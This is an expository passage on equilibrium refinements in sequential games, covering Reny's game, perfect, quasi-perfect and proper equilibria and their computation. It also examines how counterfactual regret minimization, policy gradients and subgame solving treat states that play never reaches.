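In the zero-sum version of Reny's game, player 2 loses whatever player 1 receives. The ordinary linear program has player 1 stop, leaves t undetermined, and accepts any y(D2) from 1/2 to 1. Under the second kind of minimum, with ε below 1/2, player 2 continues with probability at least ε, so player 1 does better to put weight on A1A1′ than on A1D1′. Player 1 therefore gives A1D1′ the minimum of ε² and A1A1′ the rest of x(A1). Player 2 then loses x(A1) by stopping and 3(x(A1) − ε²) by continuing. Because x(A1) is at least ε, player 2 loses less by stopping and continues only with the minimum probability. Each unit of weight on A1 then earns player 1 about 1 + 2ε, less than the 2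 from stopping, so player 1 also keeps that weight to the minimum.

| Sequence | Weight in the perturbed game | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 − ε | 1 |
| A1 | ε | 0 |
| A1D1′ | ε² | 0 |
| A1A1′ | ε − ε² | 0 |
| D2 | 1 − ε | 1 |
| A2 | ε | 0 |

The probability of A1′ at the second move is (ε − ε²)/ε = 1 − ε, which approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. The missing value of t comes from the ratio of the two weights, which has a nonzero limit even though both weights go to 0.

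The perturbation also fixes player 2's choice at D2, an information set that player 2's own plan does not rule out. This has practical value because if player 1 blunders by continuing, player 2 now loses 1, whereas the ordinary program also allows a choice that loses 2.

In Reny's original game, the same minimums eliminate the equilibrium in which player 1 stops, just as a minimum on every action did.

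Farina and Sandholm warn that giving every sequence the same minimum ε can produce a limit that isn't even subgame perfect, and this happens in the zero-sum version of Reny's game. A1D1′ and A1A1′ would each need weight ε, so A1 would need 2ε. Player 1 wants to continue as rarely as it can, so it gives A1 exactly 2ε, which leaves ε for each continuation. Each continuation's share of A1's weight is then 1/2 for every ε, so t is 1/2 in the limit, although A1′ earns 3 and D1′ earns nothing. With the graded minimums, A1 gets at least ε while its continuations need only ε² each, so nearly all of the weight can go to the better one.

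The error can spread to other players. In Farina and Sandholm's example, player 1 can immediately take a payoff of 2. If it doesn't, player 2 chooses between a branch worth 0 and a branch where player 1 picks either 1 or −2 for itself and player 2 gets the negative of that amount. Player 1 should pick 1, so player 2 should choose the branch worth 0. Uniform minimums make player 1 pick each option half the time, which gives player 1 an average of −1/2, so player 2 chooses the wrong branch.

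### Making costly mistakes rarer

Neither definition restricts which mistakes are more common. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium of 1978 does, by assuming that players are more careful about errors that cost them more. In the form that Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, use, every pure strategy has positive probability and

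$$\sigma_i(s)\le\epsilon\,\sigma_i(s')\quad\text{whenever}\quad u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})<u_i(s',\sigma_{-i}).$$

A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. The definition uses only the table of strategies and payoffs, not information sets.

In Reny's original game, suppose player 1 almost always stops and player 2 continues with a tiny probability δ. Player 1 then earns 1 + 2δ from (A1, A1′) and 1 − δ from (A1, D1′). Because (A1, D1′) is the worse mistake, properness limits its probability to at most ε times that of (A1, A1′). If player 2 sees A1, it must therefore expect A1′ with probability at least 1/(1 + ε), and it should continue. Then player 1 should continue as well, so stopping is not a proper outcome. Dilmé's trembles could sustain stopping because they allowed the self-harming (A1, D1′) to be much more common than the harmless (A1, A1′).

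Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of the table yields a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every sequential game with that table. This supports Kohlberg and Mertens's view that the reduced normal form is enough. The reduced table has a single row for stopping, which doesn't specify what player 1 would do later, but the relative frequency of the two mistaken rows determines t.

This result rests on a demanding assumption. In the example, player 1 must make the worse of the two mistakes incomparably less often, even though they differ in payoff by only 3δ, which goes to zero. Real players, and presumably trained ones, have little reason to be so careful about a difference that almost never affects their payoff.

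Computing a proper equilibrium is also awkward because the definition compares every pair of pure strategies, and the card player in the earlier example has over a million. Earlier sequence-form perturbations worked at one information set at a time, so they could not express comparisons between whole strategies. Hou and colleagues instead compare sequences, of which the card player has only 41, by assigning each a maximal payoff. They prove that the resulting equilibrium is equivalent to normal-form proper equilibrium, and that setting minimum probabilities for suitable groups of sequences also produces it. They then add logarithmic or entropy terms to the payoffs and follow a smooth path of equilibria to the solution as those terms vanish. They credit Zhang and colleagues with a related result, which the two groups reached independently in 2026.

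### Taking the limit on a computer

In a two-player zero-sum game, each perturbed problem is a linear program that contains ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the original program, which leaves play unspecified at states the plan never reaches, so an algorithm has to find the limit some other way.

Miltersen and Sørensen treat ε as a symbol in the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs, and compare expressions in ε as if ε were smaller than any positive number. The simplex method can take exponential time, and Farina, Gatti and Sandholm found in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* that this version doesn't scale to large games. A formula also gives a numerical ε small enough to produce the right answer, but that ε is so tiny that ordinary floating-point arithmetic fails and exact arithmetic is far too slow.

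Farina and colleagues instead start with a moderate ε and solve an ordinary linear program. Its solution has a basis, roughly the list of variables that are free to differ from zero. The algorithm tests whether the same basis would stay optimal for every smaller ε. If so, it takes the limit of that solution as ε goes to zero. Otherwise, it halves ε and solves again.

The test has to detect conditions that hold at the current ε but fail closer to zero. For example, 100ε² − ε is positive at ε = 0.1 and negative everywhere between 0 and 0.01. Farina and colleagues expand each optimality condition in powers of ε and check the sign of the first nonzero coefficient, which is −1 in this example. They prove that the whole procedure takes polynomial time. It needs only one round for the zero-sum version of Reny's game, because the pattern in the table is the same for every ε below 1/2.

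The algorithm computed both perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria for Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two simplified forms of poker, and for Goofspiel, a bidding card game. It solved games with tens of thousands of nodes in a few minutes, and the largest were up to 10,000 times bigger than earlier methods could handle.

Linear programming still treats the game as one large block of constraints. *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) instead presents a learning method that updates each information set in turn, moving up the tree. Two methods from 2017 already did this, but they kept the tremble size fixed, so they approximated an equilibrium of a perturbed game and were not guaranteed to reach a perfect equilibrium of the original.

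Bernasconi and colleagues' players maximize their payoff plus an entropy term, which rewards randomizing and makes the solution unique. Its strength is 1/λ. At an information set with $n_I$ actions, the update has the form

$$\beta(a\mid I)=\epsilon+(1-\epsilon n_I)\frac{e^{g_a}}{\sum_b e^{g_b}},$$

where $g_a$ is a running score for action a. This is a softmax with a floor of ε under every action. Both ε and 1/λ shrink during learning, and the entropy term must shrink faster.

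The order in which the floor and the entropy term vanish matters. In one example, the minimizing player has two actions that do equally well against everything its opponent uses in equilibrium, but one does better against a third action that the opponent would choose only by mistake. If the floor vanishes first, the entropy term splits the available probability of 1/3 equally, giving each action 1/6. In the only perfect equilibrium, the better action gets the whole 1/3. Entropy keeps probabilities positive at each stage, but it doesn't replace trembles, because it favours mixing evenly between actions that do equally well against equilibrium play.

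Bernasconi and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel. They measured how much a player could gain at each information set if play had reached it, averaged over all the sets. The average gain was orders of magnitude smaller with their method than with counterfactual regret minimization, a standard algorithm for computing poker strategies, or with versions of their own method that fixed ε at 0.01 or 0.001.

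They also measured the Nash gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to best replies from the start of the game. Their method had the smallest gap in Kuhn poker and roughly matched counterfactual regret minimization in Leduc. In Goofspiel it did worse than two algorithms that aim only at Nash equilibrium. So with the same computing time, better behaviour at rarely reached states can mean a slightly weaker guarantee from the start of the game.

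### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

Anagnostides and colleagues summarize decades of results as showing that computing a refined equilibrium is mostly no harder than computing any equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, both tasks take polynomial time. In other two-player games, both are complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient algorithm.

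Etessami proved that, in games with three or more players, approximating a sequential, perfect or quasi-perfect equilibrium is as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium in a game with simultaneous moves. All of these problems are equivalent to approximating a fixed point of a function built from simple arithmetic. Requiring perfection therefore adds no complexity, but approximating a Nash equilibrium is already impractical in large games of this kind.

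In a game given as a payoff table, it is easy to check whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, but with three players it is NP-hard to check whether a profile is perfect. An efficient test for perfection would therefore also solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient algorithm.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that this holds even when all players have identical payoffs. Such games are potential games, in which a single function rises and falls with the payoff of any player who changes strategy alone. Reny's original game is also a potential game. Every potential game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and players can reach one by switching to better strategies one at a time until nobody can gain by switching. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is equally difficult, including in sequential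 games.

Some of their other results are less reassuring:

- In certain potential games, players who keep switching to best replies reach a Nash equilibrium quickly but take exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one. In others the reverse is true.
- In some three-player games with identical payoffs, a profile can pass the test for mistakes that are doubly exponentially rare and still be far from every perfect equilibrium.

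The second result gives reason to doubt that training with a small, fixed amount of randomness always ends up close to a refined equilibrium. But a perturbed form of gradient descent does lead towards refined equilibria in potential games whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions. Perfect equilibria can be arbitrarily better for the players than the equilibria that learning typically reaches.

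Marchesi and Gatti study games in which a mediator privately recommends an action to a player whenever that player reaches an information set. Players may fail to follow a recommendation by mistake, independently each time. Marchesi and Gatti require that following the recommendations be a perfect equilibrium, and they show how to compute such a scheme in polynomial time for any number of players.

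### When one player never errs

The usual refinements have both players tremble. Farina and Sandholm argue that a program playing against people need only worry about the people's mistakes. In their one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, the program (the "machine player") makes no errors and only its opponent's sequences have minimum weights. If ℓ(ε) is the list of those minimums, the machine player can find its plan x from a variant of the earlier linear program:

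$$\max_{x,q}\ (U\ell(\epsilon))^\top x+(f-F\ell(\epsilon))^\top q\quad\text{subject to}\quad F^\top q\le U^\top x,\ \ Ex=e,\ \ x\ge0.$$

The objective's first term is the machine's payoff against the mistakes its opponent is forced to make, and the second is the payoff it can guarantee against the rest of the opponent's play. At ε = 0, this is the original program. When ε is very small, the mistakes break ties between plans with the same guarantee. Because ε appears only in the objective, the computation is faster than for any earlier refinement.

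Because of this efficiency, the machine's weights may be zero, so its plan can again leave actions unspecified at states its own choices rule out. In the zero-sum version of Reny's game, a machine in player 1's role stops with certainty, which leaves t undetermined. A machine in player 2's role still learns to choose D2, because its opponent's tremble brings play to that decision. The machine therefore has to meet only Reny's weaker requirement, as Dilmé's argument implies.

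Farina and Sandholm also caution against using the concept when the players' interests are not directly opposed. Suppose the firm in the entry game is the machine and the incumbent is the player who errs. If the firm stays out with certainty, the incumbent never gets to move, so the concept does not rule out the incumbent's empty threat to fight.

### Only the mistakes that someone has seen

Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, objects that all these concepts assume too many mistakes. If an opponent has made one odd move, we know that it makes that move with positive probability, but we have no reason to suppose that it might do anything at all elsewhere. Ganzfried proposes assuming that the opponent is as rational as possible given what we have observed.

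His example is a small poker game. Each player puts in $0.50. Player 1 has a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, knows which, and can bet 0, 1 or 2. Player 2 then calls or folds. In equilibrium, player 1 bets 2 with every winning hand and with two-thirds of losing hands, and never bets 1. Player 2 calls a bet of 2 with probability 1/3, and can call a bet of 1 with any probability α between 1/2 and 2/3.

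The perfect, quasi-perfect, one-sided and extensive-form proper refinements all allow every α in that range. One can choose the trembles so that a bet of 1 comes from a winning hand two times in three. Player 2 then loses 0.5 on average whether they call or fold, so every α is a best reply.

Ganzfried requires only that the total probability of betting 1 be at least ε, and lets player 1 choose which hand to do it with. Player 1 picks the cheaper mistake. Betting 1 costs it 2/3 − α with a winning hand and 2α − 1 with a losing hand:

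| Player 2's calling probability | Cost of betting 1 with a winning hand | Cost of betting 1 with a losing hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

If α is below 5/9, mistakenly betting 1 loses less with a losing hand than with a winning one. A bet of 1 would then always be a bluff, and player 2 should always call. If α is above 5/9, only winning hands would bet 1, and player 2 should always fold. Only α = 5/9 is consistent, and it also maximizes player 2's smallest possible gain from the mistake it has just seen.

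This seems a sensible default when nothing else is known about the opponent, but it still assumes that the opponent's mistakes lose as little as possible. A person who bets 1 may not know that 2 is the right size. Ganzfried discusses that explanation, which favours calling half the time, and recommends using real information about opponents whenever it is available. He demonstrates the concept only on this game and leaves its scalability to future work.

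He also suggests that the idea should extend to games that aren't zero-sum, though it would need an addition. In Reny's original game, suppose player 2 sees A1, and we require only that A1 have probability at least ε. Player 1 may still plan to play D1′ next, since player 2 stops before that move could lower player 1's payoff, and player 2 stops because it expects D1′. The bad equilibrium therefore survives. Ganzfried acknowledges that longer games require a further decision about future trembles, and in this example that decision determines the outcome.

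### What a refinement buys when the value is already safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy has the same worst-case value, so using a refinement to choose among them can't improve that guarantee. The choice can help only when the opponent errs. If player 1 in the zero-sum version of Reny's game blunders in 5% of games and then plays A1′, moving from y(D2) = 1/2 to y(D2) = 1 raises player 2's average payoff by 0.05 per game.

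It is less clear whether such gains matter in larger games. Farina and Sandholm tested their one-sided refinement on standard test games and on an endgame from the match in which the poker program Libratus beat top professionals. They report that it tends to do better than an ordinary Nash strategy against imperfect opponents. But Libratus won that match by approximating Nash equilibrium without any refinement.

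Farina and colleagues also mention 2014 experiments by Čermák and others on two small poker variants with six cards and two rounds of betting. Against two models of opponents' mistakes, equilibria that merely avoided dominated strategies did as well as quasi-perfect ones. Farina and colleagues reply that this isn't true in general. Few poker strategies are dominated, because the opponent nearly always has a chance to err later, so an undominated strategy may still pass up a profit now in the hope of gaining more from a later mistake. Their argument is sound, but it shows that the gain can exist while giving little indication of its size. These definitions also assume that mistakes are vanishingly rare, whereas real opponents err often and in patterns, and using a good model of those patterns would probably earn more than any refinement.

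Computing the limit exactly preserves the full guarantee but takes longer than stopping at a fixed tremble, which lowers the guarantee slightly. With ε = 0.01, player 1's perturbed plan in the zero-sum version of Reny's game guarantees it 1.99 instead of 2.

An opponent's mistake can never bring play to an excluded state, so working out t is worth the effort for Player 1 only if it continues by accident or someone else puts it at its second move. A designer who is sure that neither will happen can reasonably use the one-sided version and leave the entry blank. Anyone who isn't sure needs a refinement in which the machine also makes small mistakes.

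## What training settles at states the policy does not reach

Few learned policies come from a solver that assumes the machine will sometimes make small mistakes. Training usually starts from arbitrary behaviour and changes it in response to results, so what a policy would do at a state it avoids depends on whether training ever adjusted its behaviour there. Counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for poker, can keep improving a player's choices at states the player's own policy never reaches. Policy-gradient methods cannot do this because they adjust a policy using games it has played.

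### Counterfactual regret minimization, step by step

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. Regret is the extra payoff a player would have received by doing something else. CFR plays the game against itself many times and keeps a running total of regret for every action at every information set. After N iterations the total for action a at player i's information set I is

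$$R^N(I,a)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_{-i}^n(I)\,\bigl[u_i(\beta^n_{I\to a}\mid I)-u_i(\beta^n\mid I)\bigr].$$

Here $\beta^n$ is the strategy profile on iteration n, and $\beta^n_{I\to a}$ is the same profile except that player i takes action a at I. The weight $x_{-i}^n(I)$ is the part of the reach probability that comes from the other players and chance, without player i's own factor. CFR therefore evaluates each decision as if the player had deliberately played to get there, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual".

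On the next iteration, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

In Reny's original game, every action therefore starts with probability 1/2. At player 1's second move, A1′ is worth 3 and the current mixture is worth 1.5. Player 2 continues half the time, so A1′ gains regret of 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75. For player 2, continuing is worth 1.5 and the current mixture 1.25, so A2 gains 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.125. At the start, continuing is worth 1.25 to player 1, compared with 2 for stopping, so D1 gains 0.375 and A1 loses the same amount. Updating both players at once gives:

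| Iteration | Chance of A1 | Chance of A2 | Chance of A1′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On iteration 2 player 1 stops, which excludes its second move. CFR still updates that move because player 2 would continue, and D1′ loses another 3 points. Player 2's move gets no update, because player 1 never leads play there. At the start, stopping is now worth 2 to player 1 and continuing is worth 3, so the total for A1 rises from −0.375 to 0.625. Because its choice at the excluded state had already improved, player 1 returns to a part of the game it had just abandoned.

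*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the weighting as ensuring non-zero updates even at rarely visited information sets. This is true of sets that are rare because of the player's own choices, but not of sets that the other players never lead to. In their poker experiments, Zinkevich and colleagues drew new cards at random on each iteration, which left 6,378 of about 57 million information sets reachable, and they skipped the rest, where the weight was zero. Because the cards changed each time, chance eventually led to every set. But if another player settles on one action, the sets that can be reached only through that player's other actions keep a weight of zero.

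Suppose CFR starts with stored regrets that favour D1, D2 and D1′. Player 1 stops at the start, so player 2's weight is zero. Player 2 would stop too, so the weight at player 1's second move is also zero. Player 1 has no reason to change the first move, because continuing would earn 1 instead of 2. Nothing changes however long the algorithm runs, and the players keep the outcome worth 2 instead of reaching the one worth 3. The perturbed games of the previous section would prevent this by keeping both weights positive.

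### What the average contains

The strategies from individual iterations can cycle forever, so CFR normally returns their average. Zinkevich and colleagues weight it by the player's own factor:

$$\bar\beta_i(a\mid I)=\frac{\sum_n x_i^n(I)\,\beta_i^n(a\mid I)}{\sum_n x_i^n(I)}.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is below ε, the players' average strategies form a Nash equilibrium to within 2ε. The bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training iterations.

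Because of the weighting, iterations on which a player avoids a state contribute nothing to the average there. In the table, the average chance of A1′ is still 1/2 after two iterations, since player 1 stopped on iteration 2. It rises to 7/9 after three iterations and 15/17 after four.

In the zero-sum version of Reny's game, the average never recovers. Player 1's totals after iteration 1 are the same as before, but player 2 now prefers to stop. From iteration 2 on, the strategies are D1, D2 and A1′, and neither later move gets another update. The average probability of A1 after N iterations is 1/(2N), which goes to zero as it should. The average probability of A1′ stays at 1/2, even though player 1 chooses A1′ on every iteration after the first, because the average at that move includes only the initial coin toss.

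Poor choices at states a policy's own play never reaches don't weaken its guarantee, so a good score tells us little about those choices. The poker strategy that Zinkevich and colleagues computed could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to the best opponent in their simplified version of the game. That figure measures the loss from the first card onward, so poor choices at states the strategy rules out cannot affect it.

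### Policy gradients multiply both factors

A policy-gradient method plays games with the current policy and shifts its parameters in the direction that raises the expected payoff. The gradient has one term for each information set, weighted by how often the current policies visit it, $x_i(I)\,x_{-i}(I)$. The term contains each action's advantage, which is its value minus the policy's average value there. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) show in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* that this advantage equals CFR's regret for one iteration divided by $x_{-i}(I)$. Weighting the advantage therefore gives CFR's regret multiplied by the player's own factor, $x_i(I)$.

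In Reny's original game, players 1 and 2 continue with probabilities a and b. The payoff changes with t at the rate 3ab, while CFR's regrets for A1′ and D1′ differ by 3b, whatever the value of a. If player 1 continues once in a thousand games and player 2 continues half the time, sampled play reaches the last move once in 2,000 games, and it never gets there if a is zero.

This can greatly slow learning even when no probability is exactly zero. Suppose that each of the three decisions uses a softmax and that training follows the exact gradient with a step size of one. If all probabilities start at 1/2, player 1's chance of continuing falls to about 0.27 over 11 steps. By then player 2 and player 1's later self have improved enough to make continuing worthwhile, and the chance rises again. If player 1 instead starts with a 1% chance of continuing, that chance falls to about 0.2% and starts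 to rise only after roughly 1,100 steps. Every correction that could make continuing worthwhile is proportional to player 1's chance of continuing, a, which keeps shrinking in the meantime.

Sampling with a more exploratory policy helps, but it adds variance. Monte Carlo versions of CFR sample this way and correct for the exploration by dividing the results by the probabilities of the sampled actions. A result that exploration reaches once in a thousand games may then count a thousand times as much. Srinivasan and colleagues name this variance as one of the method's two main problems. The other is that CFR doesn't generalize from one state to another unless someone merges states by hand, as Zinkevich and colleagues did when they grouped similar poker hands.

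A zero gradient term at a state doesn't keep a neural network's behaviour there fixed, because updates at visited states change parameters that the network also uses elsewhere. In Reny's game, suppose the network represents both of player 1's decisions as a choice between "stop" and "continue". Training it to stop at the start could then make it more likely to stop at the last move too, where stopping earns nothing. That would lower t, which makes stopping at the start even better by comparison. With a different representation, the same training might leave t unchanged or raise it. The game's payoffs do not determine which happens, because no payoff from the excluded state enters the calculation.

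### Rationality at the sets the others lead to

CFR's equilibrium guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. For other games, *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) analyses the whole history of training instead of its average. A hypothetical mediator picks one past iteration at random and privately recommends to each player the strategy it used then. The history is rational in hindsight with respect to a given type of systematic change if no player could have gained by changing its recommendations in that way.

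In an external deviation, a player ignores the recommendations and plays one fixed strategy throughout. CFR's regrets correspond to counterfactual deviations, in which the player plays toward one chosen information set, takes a chosen action there, and follows the recommendations everywhere else. There are far fewer counterfactual deviations than external ones. For example, a player who makes 20 two-way choices in a row has over a million external deviations but only 40 counterfactual ones.

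The original versions of this work claimed that ruling out profitable counterfactual deviations also rules out profitable external ones. Revan MacQueen found a counterexample in 2022. Player 1 first chooses left or right. If player 1 chooses left, the game ends and player 1 wins 1. If player 1 chooses right, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 sees that choice before choosing again, losing 2 with left and winning 2 with right. The mediator always recommends left at all three of player 1's information sets, and recommends left and right equally often to player 2.

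Player 1 could earn 2 by always choosing right. But a counterfactual deviation follows only one path, so it can correct only one of the two later choices. With that deviation, player 1 wins 2 half the time and loses 2 half the time, which averages 0 and is worse than the 1 from obeying. These recommendations therefore pass the test for counterfactual deviations. Both bad choices are at sets that player 1's recommended first move rules out.

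The correction is to apply the test from every information set, including those. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, define the full regret of a deviation φ from I as

$$\rho_I(\phi;s)=v_I(\phi(s_i);s_{-i})-v_I(\phi_{\prec I}(s_i);s_{-i}),$$

where s is the recommended profile and $\phi_{\prec I}$ makes the deviation's changes only before I, then returns to the recommendations. The value $v_I$ is the expected payoff from I onward, multiplied by the probability of reaching I when player i uses the strategy in the parentheses. The own factor thus belongs to the deviation, which may go where the recommendations never would. A distribution of recommendations is observably sequentially rational if the average of $\rho_I$ is at most zero for every deviation and every information set.

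In MacQueen's game, switching from left to right after player 2 chooses left gains 4 points. Player 2 chooses left half the time, so the full regret there is 2 and the recommendations fail. If recommendations pass the test against the small family of single-path deviations at every information set, they also pass against the much larger family those deviations come from. The same difficulty arises when checking Nash equilibrium one move at a time, and Cao and Dang avoid it with an auxiliary strategy.

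Morrill and colleagues prove that CFR approaches observable sequential rationality for counterfactual and external deviations, in games with any number of players and any mixture of interests. "Observable" means that the result excludes information sets the other players never lead to. At such an information set $I$, $v_I$ is zero, so any behaviour is acceptable. Morrill and colleagues consider this inconsequential for judging past play, since the situation never arose. That seems right, but the result gives no assurance about a policy that will later meet other opponents.

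They also show that weighting CFR's regrets by the player's own factor in the probability of reaching a state, as policy gradients do, changes which deviations the method protects against. Idealized policy-gradient methods, with a separate entry for every state, leave no regret for deviations that alter a single action. Suppose a one-player game pays 1 for choosing "in" twice and nothing otherwise. A policy of "out" at both decisions has no such regret, because changing either choice alone still pays nothing. CFR learns "in" at the second decision even while the player stays out at the first, and then corrects the first.

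The methods and the equilibrium concepts can now be compared by where each one puts pressure on a player's choice:

| Status of the information set | Reny | Kreps and Wilson | CFR's iterations | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On path | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Allowed, but the others don't lead there | yes | yes | no | no |
| Excluded, though the others would lead there | no | yes | yes | no |
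| Excluded, and the others wouldn't lead there | no | yes | no | no |

Reny's weak sequential rationality requires good choices wherever the player's own factor in the reach probability is positive, whereas CFR guarantees them wherever the factor from the other players and chance is positive. Training by CFR therefore does not approximate weak sequential rationality. Policy-gradient training provides less than CFR guarantees or Reny requires.

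The guarantee also applies to the sequence of iterations and may not hold for the average strategy. Suppose player 2 in Reny's game always continues, and stopping gives player 1 a payoff of 4 instead of 2. From the second iteration on, CFR has player 1 stop, and choose A1′ at the second move, which is no longer reached, so regret there goes to zero. The average strategy, weighted by player 1's own reach probability, still has t = 1/2.

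### Advice after a deviation

A mediator who recommends actions must also decide what to tell a player who has disobeyed. In Forges and von Stengel's extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the relevant information set. Most computer scientists define this equilibrium over reduced strategies, which specify no actions at information sets that earlier recommendations rule out, so a player who deviates gets no informative advice for the rest of the game. Morrill and colleagues report that von Stengel told them he had intended players to keep receiving recommendations regardless of what they had done.

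In their example, player 1 first chooses normal or better seats, privately and at no extra cost. Then each of the two players chooses event X or Y. If they attend different events, both get nothing. With normal seats, player 1 gets 2 at Y and 1 at X. Better seats add 1. The mediator recommends normal seats and then sends both players to the same event, X or Y with equal probability.

Obeying earns player 1 an average of 1.5. If player 1 upgrades and still hears which event to attend, it earns 2.5, so the recommendations are not an equilibrium. If the advice ends after the upgrade, player 1 has to guess. Choosing Y then earns 3 half the time, which averages the same 1.5 as obeying, so player 1 has no reason to disobey. Whether this obviously wasteful arrangement counts as an equilibrium therefore depends on the blank entry.

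The convention of ending advice once a player deviates survives because it makes computation easier. If the advice continued, the player could base later choices on every recommendation so far, and with two actions per decision there are 1,024 possible records of recommendations after ten decisions. Morrill and colleagues note that with reduced strategies the number of records grows only linearly with depth. A designer who wants obedience may also prefer to stop the advice, since continuing it can make disobedience more profitable.

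Even correlated equilibrium, the strictest classical notion, allows wasteful recommendations at states that play never reaches. Suppose player 1 first chooses whether to go out, and staying home gives it a payoff of 3. The mediator recommends staying home, but would still make the wasteful recommendations if player 1 went out. Player 1 has no reason to disobey, because going out would earn it at most 2.5 on average. So this is a correlated equilibrium, but it isn't observably sequentially rational, because the upgrade would add a point at the decision about seats, which staying home rules out.

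### Training every set directly

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) presents PBE-CFR, a version of CFR that trains every information set. It measures regret at each set as if play had already arrived there, which removes the weighting by the other players' reach probabilities. It also averages all iterations equally, which removes the weighting by the player's own reach probability. In the zero-sum version of Reny's game, the average t after 100 iterations is 0.995 instead of 1/2.

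The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to form beliefs at information sets that play reaches. Bayes' rule doesn't apply at other sets, so there the algorithm ranks histories by plausibility. A history becomes less plausible with each action in it that the strategy gives zero probability. The algorithm then treats the most plausible histories in the set as equally likely. This satisfies Giacomo Bonanno's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is weaker than sequential equilibrium but easier to check. However, the equal split is a convention, and the player's learned responses at these sets depend on it.

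Dropping the own factor also has a drawback, because the average may then play quite differently from the strategies whose regret the algorithm kept low. Suppose player 2 always continues. On half the iterations, player 1 continues and chooses A1′. On the other half, player 1 stops, with D1′ as its unused choice. Play then ends at (3, 3) half the time. The ordinary average reproduces this, since it continues half the time and then always chooses A1′. An equal average also continues half the time but then chooses A1′ only half the time, so it ends at (3, 3) in a quarter of games.

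Konicki and colleagues' proof of convergence for two-player zero-sum games relies on the average strategy having no more local regret than the iterations had. That step isn't obvious given this difference between averages, so their measurements are the more useful evidence. They ran the algorithm on about 2,000 games of mixed interests, based on the bidding game Goofspiel, and recorded the largest gain available from changing one action at any information set. With payoffs of around 10, this gain averaged about 0.01. Ten times as many iterations reduced it by only 30% in the smaller games and 15% in the larger ones, so it may level off above zero. Running times were usually longer than CFR's but of the same order of magnitude.

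Konicki and colleagues also used the algorithm inside a training loop that repeatedly solves a small model of a large game, trains new policies against the solution with deep reinforcement learning, and adds them to the model. On a Goofspiel variant, the algorithm mostly produced better models than ordinary CFR did, though the comparison averaged only five trials. On a bargaining game, there was no clear winner. They suggest that the bargaining models contained few information sets with more than one history, which left little for beliefs to improve.

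### Computing a strategy on arrival

A program can also wait until it reaches a state to work out what to do there. It starts with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and solves the rest of the game more carefully during play. This is easy when players see every earlier move. If someone puts player 1 at the last move of Reny's game, a short search finds A1′ whatever the blueprint contains.

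Search from the current state also relies on a disputed assumption, at player 2's move, that player 1 will choose well from then on despite having deviated. Kreps and Wilson make the same assumption, so Reny's objection applies to search too.

Hidden information adds a further problem, because the solver needs probabilities for what it can't see. One approach, called unsafe solving, computes them by Bayes' rule, assuming the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. If the opponent hasn't, the new strategy may be worse than the blueprint. The probabilities are undefined when the blueprint gives the observed moves probability zero, because Bayes' rule would then divide by zero.

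Safe methods instead solve an artificial "gadget game", in which the opponent may either enter the remaining part of the game or leave with what it could already have earned against the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that this reintroduces the earlier problem with unreached states. In the paper's example, player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 can forfeit, for a payoff of −1, or guess, for a payoff of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads half the time, which earns player 1 an average of 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails.

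In the gadget game, any strategy that gives player 2 no reason to enter is an equilibrium. The blueprint itself qualifies, forfeits included, because player 2 can just as well leave. But player 2 cannot leave in the real game, and so meets the bad strategy there:

| Player 1's strategy | Against heads | Against tails |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: forfeit 1/2, heads 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Solution of the "max-margin" gadget: heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
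| Equilibrium of the full game: heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The max-margin gadget maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint. It gains 0.75 against each choice, but because the blueprint was worse against tails, it favours heads.

In the gadget game, player 1's decision is off path only because player 2 leaves. Player 1's own strategy allows the decision to be reached, so Reny's requirement would already rule out forfeiting there. Kubíček and colleagues achieve the same by making player 2 enter with a small probability. Unlike the refinements in the previous section, theirs needs mistakes only at the artificial entry decisions. They set the relative probabilities from the blueprint and raise any below 0.001, which provides a probability wherever Bayes' rule would otherwise be undefined.

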